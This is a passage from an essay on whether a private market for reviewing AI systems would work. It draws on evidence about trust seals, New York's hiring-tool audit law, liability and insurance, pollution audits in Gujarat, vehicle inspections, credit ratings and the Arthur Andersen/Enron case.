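Catalini and colleagues offer this part of the argument as a sketch, with a full formal treatment to follow. They assume that firms bear only part of the harm, and from this they conclude that firms check too little. They don't measure how much of the harm firms bear, so the payroll company's share could be 5 percent or 50.

### When the wrong firms buy the certificate

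A careful company could escape the lemons market by proving that it checks its work. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more when the evidence is credible, and a certificate from an outside reviewer is an obvious way to provide it. Websites tried this in the late 1990s, when organisations such as TRUSTe began selling seals that sites could display to reassure visitors.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with software. The software entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman, who sat on the company's advisory board, treated a site as untrustworthy if it failed these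 tests.

Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site therefore had reason to trust it less if it had the seal.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In his data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones.

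Economists call this pattern adverse selection, in which the customers a seller least wants are the most eager to buy. A site that people already trust gains little from a seal, while one that alarms them may gain a lot. If the seal costs 5 and is worth 4 to the honest site and 9 to the dishonest one, only the dishonest site buys it. A strict reviewer could prevent this by rejecting the dishonest site, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

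In principle, visitors should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and nobody would then pay for it. Edelman suggests that such a seal can survive if visitors learn slowly, because the reputation earned by early members protects later ones. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this explanation. By Edelman's measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he judged past members by their later behaviour, so a site that became untrustworthy after leaving the scheme would count as having been untrustworthy while it was a member.

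TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Its seal concerned privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could meet TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But Edelman cites an earlier study of 200 sites, which found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Certified sites may also have done worse because they were more complex and had more ways to fail the tests. Yet when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the TRUSTe seal still did worse.

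BBBOnLine, a seal program that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Of the 287 sites in the sample that it had certified, only 3 (1 percent) were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates in total. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

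Risky firms also bought audits in the study by Ichev and colleagues, but their lenders could read the accounts and charge more for the risk. Most web users saw only a badge. A cheap review easily satisfies people who can't examine it and who each have little at stake, so a firm that wants to reassure them may buy the least demanding review available. This can happen even when reviewers report honestly.

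### What happened when New York required audits

If firms won't buy enough review, a government can order them to. New York City did this for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

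The people the law protects resemble the payroll company's workers. A biased tool mostly harms rejected applicants, who are neither the employer's customers nor the tool's buyers. Applicants often don't know that an employer has used such a tool, according to a statement from the New York State Comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. They can hardly avoid an employer because of a tool they don't know about.

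*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues (2024), who found only 19 audits in the law's first six months. This figure doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its managers, not the software, make the important decisions.

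A shortage of auditors doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Eticas, which sells bias audits, built software to test hiring tools specifically for this law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the company says the software costs a fraction of what a manual audit does. This is a seller's description of its own product, but it suggests that employers who wanted an inexpensive audit could find one.

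Employers that skipped the audit had little reason to fear the consequences. The state Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

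DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. DCWP hadn't fully investigated these, but they suggest that some employers were buying audits that passed the city's review without meeting the law's requirements.

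*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law largely lets the auditor decide how to get access to the hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that committed one violation every day for a year could owe as much as $547,500. But if an audit costs $20,000 and the chance of being caught is 1 percent, the expected penalty is at most $5,475 and breaking the law is cheaper. The chance of being caught would have to rise to about 3.7 percent before the audit paid for itself. The employers that had published audits were also the easiest to inspect, so publishing a poor audit may have been riskier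 than publishing none.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. Among other changes, it will monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and get more technical help with its reviews. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, expect the agreed changes to make enforcement more consistent.

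New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a wider study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees.

Mandates can create demand for audits, despite New York's experience. The United States requires public companies to have audits, and they buy them. But a mandate creates demand only to the extent that someone can identify the firms it covers, judge whether their audits are any good and penalise those that fall short. New York City did little of this in the first two years, so employers had little reason to buy more than a token audit.

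### Making firms pay for harm

A government could instead make firms pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much review to buy. Catalini and colleagues prefer this remedy. They would make companies that deploy AI liable for the damage it causes, and require those running the more autonomous systems to carry insurance or set money aside. A firm that has to pay for accidents will want to prevent them, and no inspector has to decide what a good review looks like.

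How well this works depends on how often injured people receive compensation. Suppose that when the payroll company leaks bank details, victims trace the leak to the company half the time, and 30 percent of those who trace it win full compensation. The company then bears 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, of the harm to outsiders. That is less than the 20 percent needed to make the review worthwhile, so the company still declines it. If a law made companies disclose their leaks, and victims could then trace 80 percent of them, the company's share would rise to 24 percent and it would buy the review.

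Liability creates the strongest demand for review when the harm is visible and the cause is clear, as when an AI system sends money to the wrong account. Rejected job applicants would be much harder to compensate, because they would have to learn that a tool had screened them, show that it was biased and prove that they would otherwise have got the job.

Liability also does little to influence a firm that can't pay. A company with $1 million in assets that causes $50 million of damage can lose only 2 percent of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would be responsible for much more of the damage and would want to know how likely it was.

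But insurance creates demand for review only if reviewed firms pay lower premiums. If the payroll company can insure against all its losses at a fixed premium, it no longer has even its original $6,000 incentive to check the code. An insurer that recognises good reviews can restore the incentive with a discount. If the company were liable for all the harm, a review would save the insurer $26,000 in expected claims, so any discount between $10,000 and $26,000 for a reviewed system would leave both better off.

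But an insurer considers only the losses it might have to pay. If the company bears only 15 percent of the workers' losses, or $3,000, the review saves the insurer at most that amount plus the company's own $6,000. The insurer can't offer a discount large enough to cover a $10,000 review without losing money. Private insurers can pass on the incentive that liability creates, and can do so more intelligently than a court, but they can't make up for harm that the law leaves with the victims.

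Insurers that can't price the risk of AI may also add an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from a policy. A large company with this exclusion may become more careful, since it has to pay for those losses itself. A small one might go bankrupt after an accident, and no insurer would have asked it for a review beforehand.

Fire insurers could learn from many separate fires and spread the cost of each among many customers. AI failures may be less independent of one another. If 1,000 insured firms each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model with a 1 percent chance of failing everywhere at once in a given year, the average is still 10 claims a year, but all 1,000 firms file claims in the year it fails. The insurer would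 need far larger reserves or would have to limit how many customers it covered.

Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of very capable AI systems. They also think governments would first have to require standard reports of AI failures and records that investigators can check, since insurers otherwise have too little information to set prices. Insurers could probably create a good deal of demand for review where failures are frequent, limited and easy to trace, such as mistakes in invoices. They have much less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them and their customers, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

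## Reviewers chosen and paid by the firms they review

A firm that pays for a review, whether to satisfy a lender, an insurer or the law, usually also chooses the reviewer. Under this client-pays model, the reviewer's income comes from the firm whose work it judges. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor.

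The third premise of the market claim is that hired reviewers will report truthfully. To do so, they need independence, meaning the freedom to report an unwelcome finding without losing income, access or future work. A client that dislikes a report can withdraw all three. It can also go reviewer shopping, which means choosing or replacing a reviewer to get a more favourable report. The client may never have to dismiss anyone, because a reviewer who expects to lose the contract can soften the report in advance.

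### What a false report is worth to the reviewer

Suppose the insurer that let its claims assessors go hires a reviewer, who finds that the AI system refuses far too many valid claims. If the reviewer reports this, the insurer will switch to another reviewer, and the first will lose $1 million in future profit. If the reviewer signs a clean report, the truth has a 5 percent chance of coming out and costing the reviewer $10 million in damages and lost business. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million, so the reviewer can expect to lose less money by lying.

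Honesty pays only if the cost of exposure, multiplied by the chance of it, is greater than the profit lost by giving an adverse report. If exposure costs $10 million and the lost profit is $1 million, the chance of exposure must be above 10 percent. If exposure cost $30 million, even a 5 percent chance would outweigh the lost client. Exposure can cost far more than that, as it did for the auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But the truth may take years to emerge. A reviewer who discounts future losses at 8 percent a year will treat a $10 million penalty five years away as about $6.8 million today, which raises the required chance of exposure to almost 15 percent.

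The chance of exposure is probably lowest for firms like this insurer, which have nobody left to notice that a clean report is wrong.

Few reviewers would make this calculation consciously. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), who suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. A reviewer may sincerely decide that a doubtful refusal was reasonable and reach the same conclusion about the next forty.

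If the insurer can't dismiss the reviewer or influence its future work, V falls to zero. Once the reviewer has found the problem, even a 1 percent chance of exposure, with an expected cost of $100,000, makes an honest report the better choice. But the reviewer may no longer have much reason to look for problems. If a careful review costs $200,000 more than a careless one, a reviewer on a fixed fee can save that money by passing everything, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 2 percent to deter this.

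The insurer could also offer a bribe. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the bribe would have to be more than $0.5 million to exceed the reviewer's expected loss. Protection from dismissal therefore works better if somebody also checks the reviewer's work and the fee covers the cost of a proper review.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. The plants in Duflo and colleagues' study hired private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in wastewater and chimney gases and sent their findings to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator certified auditors and could withdraw the certificate of any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

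Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit under this system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

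- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

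Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. They didn't warn those auditors or give the results to the regulator, so they could compare what auditors reported under the old system with what the plants emitted.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but 59 percent of the re-measurements were above it. The auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit for 73 percent of plants, while only 19 percent of the re-measurements fell in that range. One would expect this pattern from auditors who were inventing numbers and wanted them to pass without attracting attention.

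Across all pollutants, the re-measurements showed that about 56 percent of readings under the old system met the standard. Auditors falsely reported that another 28.8 percent met it. The new system cut these false reports by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5 percent of readings, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard under the new system than when a plant had hired it. The result therefore can't be due to better firms joining the new system. It seems most of these auditors could measure pollution accurately and did so when they had good reason to.

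About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit (roughly three in ten in a given year). Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Water pollution fell by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

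The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits gave a plant reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases.

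Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with occasional re-measurement. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some back to the plant. And a randomly assigned auditor paid 15,000 rupees couldn't afford the laboratory tests.

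When auditors under the new system began earning a bonus for accuracy in the second year, the pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old system. This suggests that the bonus was one of the changes that made reports more accurate, but it isn't experimental evidence, because the researchers introduced the bonus at every plant under the new system at the same time.

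The researchers also found tentative evidence that re-measurement worked even where plants still chose and paid their auditors. Audit firms whose readings at a client's plant had recently been re-measured reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised somebody might check their readings there too. If this is right, the client-pays model may be tolerable where false reports are easy to catch. In the earlier sum, re-measurement raises p and random assignment lowers V.

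Pollution is easier to re-measure than much of what reviewers of AI systems assess. A second reviewer could re-examine 20 percent of the insurer's sampled claims, and a large disagreement with the first reviewer would be a warning. A conclusion that a company's safety procedures are adequate would be much harder to check this way, because two honest reviewers might disagree about it.

The experiment also doesn't show that a private market would correct itself. Before it began, auditors competed freely on price and the regulator could punish dishonest ones, but the market still produced unreliable reports. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned to plants and their work would be double-checked.

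### More rivals, more passes

Competition among reviewers, which supporters of a private market expect to punish bad reviewers, can also help clients punish honest ones. If other reviewers are so busy that the insurer has only a 40 percent chance of replacing a reviewer who gives it an unfavorable report, honesty costs the reviewer an expected $0.4 million, less than the $0.5 million expected penalty for lying. If new reviewers enter the market and the chance rises to 80 percent, honesty costs an expected $0.8 million and lying becomes the less expensive choice.

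Competition could also have the opposite effect. If it cuts the profit from each client to $0.4 million, even a reviewer who is certain to lose the insurer should report honestly, as long as exposure still costs $10 million. But lower profits also reduce the cost of exposure, because part of that cost is the loss of the reviewer's other clients. This calculation alone can't show which effect is stronger.

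Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, looked for evidence in vehicle emissions tests in New York State. State-licensed private garages do the testing there, and the state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more from repairs. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend over $2,200 a year on servicing, so a garage that honestly fails a car risks losing much more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test.

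The researchers used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they measured leniency by how often a garage passed cars, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and the area of the test. Any garage may test an unusually dirty car, but one whose cars pass unusually often, year after year, is probably being lenient.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that is roughly one in 80 of the failures. The effect of the first rival was probably about three times as large. Bennett and colleagues estimate that without any rivals that close, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years.

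Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers caused the difference. Nearby rivals had no effect on pass rates at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities. Rivals also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

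A further clue is that competition raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but appeared to have little effect on newer cars. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can make a faulty car look healthy by erasing the stored fault codes. This also resets the computer's self-checks, and the car has to be driven for a while before they are all complete again. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for the older cars but only one for the newer ones, so the trick was easier with the older cars.

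Bennett and colleagues say that their results don't definitively prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in ways the data don't capture. Prices were also fixed, so these garages couldn't attract customers with discounts and may have offered leniency instead. But the evidence from Gujarat suggests that letting prices vary doesn't solve the problem. Auditors there competed on price, and they could charge the least by skipping the measurements.

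Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish car inspections between 2010 and 2015 and similarly found that stations with more competition were more lenient. This was true even though Sweden regulates the market heavily and designed it to discourage rule-breaking. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method, to try to isolate differences in competition unrelated to the condition of local cars. Sweden's parliament had expected competition to lower prices and give drivers more choice while keeping safety and environmental standards high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021).

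### Shopping among honest reviewers

A client can benefit from shopping around for a reviewer even if every reviewer is honest, because honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose half of the AI systems of a certain kind are safe, and each reviewer judges a system correctly 80 percent of the time. A developer can ask several reviewers for an opinion and show customers only a clean report.

| Reviewers the developer can try | Safe systems that get a clean report | Unsafe systems that get a clean report | Chance that a system with a clean report is safe |
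|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 60% |

No reviewer in this example lies or lowers its standards. But the more reviewers the developer can try, the less a clean report means, because even an unsafe system will probably find one who misjudges it. If the developer had to publish everything, a second opinion would be useful. A system with two clean reports from two reviewers would have a 94 percent chance of being safe. (These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same test, a second opinion changes little either way.)

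*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this problem for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default. A company that wants to sell bonds asks an agency for a rating, sees the proposed rating, and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. The agencies have imperfect information and can also deliberately inflate a rating, but they lose some reputation if a bond they rated highly defaults.

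The model includes sophisticated investors, who allow for inflated ratings, and trusting investors, who take ratings at face value. A trusting investor in the example above would believe that every system with a clean report had an 80 percent chance of being safe, however many reviewers the developer had tried. Firms that have let their own checkers go are probably more likely to be trusting.

Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies often serve the market worse than one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but a second agency also gives a company another chance to get a good rating and sell overpriced bonds to trusting investors. The finding holds under a broad range of assumptions in the basic model, and under all of them in a two-period version, where an agency's reputation affects its future business.

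The model also predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more in booms, when there are more trusting investors and defaults are less likely to expose a bad rating. Agencies have more reason to inflate the ratings of companies that bring them a lot of business, too.

Bolton and colleagues would make companies pay the rating agency before it proposes a rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. They would also require publication of every rating a company requests, because companies could otherwise hide bad ones. An agency that has already been paid may put less effort into accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator oversee the agencies' methods.

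Evidence from real ratings fits parts of the model. Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

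Having only one reviewer, or a few, wouldn't guarantee honest reviews. Three agencies dominated credit rating when many of their top-rated investments failed in 2007 and 2008. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, because each auditor's reputation is worth more, but they suggest, based on recent American history, that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

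### When the people who rely on the report choose the reviewer

In all of these markets, reviewers competed to please customers who wanted a pass. Defenders of the market claim can reply that competition would reward accuracy if customers wanted the truth. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to buy payment software and hires its own reviewer to check the code. An adverse report may save the bank from an expensive mistake, so the reviewer won't lose the bank's business by writing one. If the reviewer wrongly approves the code, it could lose future work from that bank and from any other bank that hears about the error.

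A model by Wang and Xu (2015) supports this reply. In the model, more competition among agencies makes ratings less accurate when the rated companies pay for them, but it reduces rating inflation when agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings. If a third party pays, all the agencies report truthfully. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, where plants chose their own auditors, so a few clients may have valued accuracy.

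But changing who chooses the reviewer helps only if the new customer wants accuracy. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some pension fund managers take ratings at face value because their pay depends little on how well their investments perform, or because rules allow them to buy only highly rated bonds. Similarly, a purchasing manager at the bank who needs a clean report to complete a deal may prefer a lenient reviewer. An insurer looking for a reason to reject a claim, by contrast, has an interest in hiring the harshest reviewer it can find.

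The customer also has to be able to tell which reviewers are accurate. Bond investors can compare an agency's ratings with which companies later defaulted. For the bank, a review is closer to a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't judge even after they buy it, because flawed software may run for years before an attack reveals the flaw.

Getting buyers to pay for a review is also difficult. If 50 banks are considering the same software, each has a reason to wait for another to buy a report and then rely on it. They could split the cost, but they would have to agree on a reviewer. An advantage of the client-pays model is that the company selling the software can avoid this problem by paying for one review and showing it to everyone.

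Finally, the bank's reviewer needs access to the software company's code. The company may refuse, or agree only if it can approve the reviewer first, which restores much of its power to choose one. A large bank can threaten to buy from another company, but a small one may have to accept the company's terms. Reviewers can test a product from the outside without permission, much as an agency can rate a bond from public information, but Bolton and colleagues say such unsolicited ratings are extremely rare.

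Large business customers can sometimes meet all of these conditions, especially when they buy expensive products whose failures soon become obvious. The payroll company's workers and rejected job applicants can't, so someone else would have to choose and pay a reviewer on their behalf.

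## What financial auditing shows about reputation, liability and inspection

Whether a hired reviewer reports truthfully depends largely on how much it would lose if caught misreporting. Financial auditing is a good place to see how much reviewers lose in practice, because companies have hired auditors for well over a century and investors have long sued auditors when the accounts turned out to be wrong. Reputation and liability should keep client-paid reviewers honest in auditing if they can do so in any field.

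### Why a large auditor has more to lose

The classic argument that reputation keeps auditors honest comes from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). An auditor who already knows a company can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer, so each existing client brings extra profit that the auditor loses if the client leaves. This gives the client power over the auditor. But an auditor caught covering up for one client may lose others too, so the profit from those other clients gives the auditor a reason not to cheat.

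Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit, a false report has a 5 percent chance of coming to light, and a tenth of the auditor's other clients leave if it does. For an auditor with 10 other clients, a false report has an expected cost of $50,000, far less than the $1 million it would lose if an honest report drove the client away. For an auditor with 1,000 other clients, the expected cost is $5 million, which is more than it would lose by being honest. The break-even point is 200 other clients. All else being equal, big audit firms should therefore be more honest than small ones.

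The weakness in this argument is that the partner in charge of the account makes most of the decisions and may have only a few clients. If the large firm has 500 partners who share losses equally, the false report costs each of them an expected $10,000. Losing the client might cost the partner in charge several hundred thousand dollars a year, or the job, so that partner can gain from a report that the other partners would not want to sign.

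Audit firms know that a local office may be lenient with a large client, and they try to prevent this by having a second partner review the work and by sending hard questions to central specialists. Some evidence suggests that such controls usually work. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treated clients that were large relative to the local office that audited them. Among companies that might be in financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to get a going-concern report, which warns that a company may not survive the next year. Auditors seemed to be stricter with the clients their office depended on most, perhaps because a large client's collapse would damage their reputation most.

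*Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks Due to Gains and Losses* (2015) found no evidence that the effect on an audit office's reputation spread to the firm's other offices when it gained or lost a major client in an industry. If reputation is mostly local, a partner who does a bad audit in one city puts much less than the firm's whole client list at risk. But losing a major client is less serious than an exposed fraud, so its effect might not spread as far.

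### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, reported about $100 billion of revenue in 2000. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit that year and $27 million for consulting and other work. The $52 million total was less than 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. By DeAngelo's reasoning, the firm could easily have afforded to lose the account, but David Duncan, the partner who ran it, could not.

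Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, controlled. Andersen knew a lot about these transactions. A committee of Enron's board led by William Powers reported in 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on two groups of them. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the possibility that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay on.

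Andersen's internal controls also failed. Carl Bass, a partner in the central group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's transactions. Duncan's team went ahead anyway, and in 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Earlier, the auditors had proposed $51 million in corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, which reported a profit of $105 million. Enron refused to make the corrections, and Andersen signed the accounts because it judged the amount too small to matter.

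In October 2001 Enron announced a large loss and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in December. As regulators began asking questions that autumn, Andersen staff destroyed many Enron documents, and the firm admitted this in January 2002. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August.

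The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then, almost nothing was left of the firm. The criminal case was about the shredding, so neither the verdict nor its reversal settled whether the audits were honest.

Andersen lost its business after its work for Enron was exposed, and that business was worth far more than Enron's fees. The risk of such a loss didn't deter the partners who handled the account. They may have thought it was unlikely, and the firm's recent history would have supported that view. In 2001 Andersen had paid a $7 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen still had more than 2,000 public companies as clients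 when Enron failed.

### Did Andersen's bad name hurt its other clients?

*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that in the three days after Andersen admitted to shredding Enron documents, the shares of its other clients did significantly worse than expected given movements in the overall market. Clients of its Houston office did worst. This suggests that investors value an auditor's reputation and had started to doubt the accounts of companies whose only connection to Enron was a shared auditor.

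Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) disputed this in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*. Other news moved share prices on the same days, and Andersen had a different mix of clients from its rivals, with many in the energy industry, especially in Houston. They concluded that these factors, not a loss of reputation, could explain the falls. The dispute is hard to resolve because the evidence comes from one audit firm over a few days, when distrust of the auditor and bad news about oil and gas could both have lowered its clients' share prices.

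Clients left Andersen, but by the spring of 2002 they could not be sure it would survive long enough to finish their next audit. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than clients of the other large firms. If that is right, many companies moved to auditors that were no better than Andersen.

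A Japanese case gives clearer evidence that reputation matters. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) studies ChuoAoyama, a large audit firm that had failed to report a huge fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left, and larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to go. Fear of lawsuits can't explain much of this, because Japanese investors rarely sued auditors. But the clients left after the government had suspended the firm for two months, so they were responding to an official punishment as well as to the bad audit.

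### What auditors pay when investors sue

Liability could work even where reputation is local, because a court can make the whole firm pay. But the law limits how much of investors' losses an auditor bears. In the United States, investors who sue under the main rule against securities fraud must show that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless about it, not just careless. Since 1994 they have also been unable to sue an auditor merely for helping a client commit fraud. Since 1995 an auditor that didn't act knowingly has generally owed only its own share of the damages.

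Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from banks. Andersen and its international umbrella organisation paid a little over $100 million, because a collapsing audit firm has few assets to seize.

Germany went further and capped what an auditor owed for negligence. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, the cap for audits of listed companies was €4 million, so an auditor whose negligence let €1.9 billion go missing would have owed at most about 0.2 percent of the missing money. After the collapse, Germany raised the cap and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies.

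Such limits exist because auditors can't insure against unlimited claims, and because a single bad audit could otherwise destroy a firm whose other work is sound. But the limits also let legislators decide how strongly liability disciplines auditors. A market for review would not settle on a level of liability by itself.

### From peer review to public inspection

Until 2002, American audit firms largely regulated themselves by reviewing each other. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review of Andersen and found its quality controls adequate. Every large firm could expect a rival to review it in turn, so none had much reason to be harsh.

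The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the power to hire and supervise the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, including the internal audit work that Andersen had done for Enron. It also required the lead partner on each account to change every five years and chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. The company still pays its auditor, but the managers whose figures are under review have less control over the choice of auditor.

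The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors (SEC, 2026). The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so audit firms can't cut off its funding by withholding payment. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

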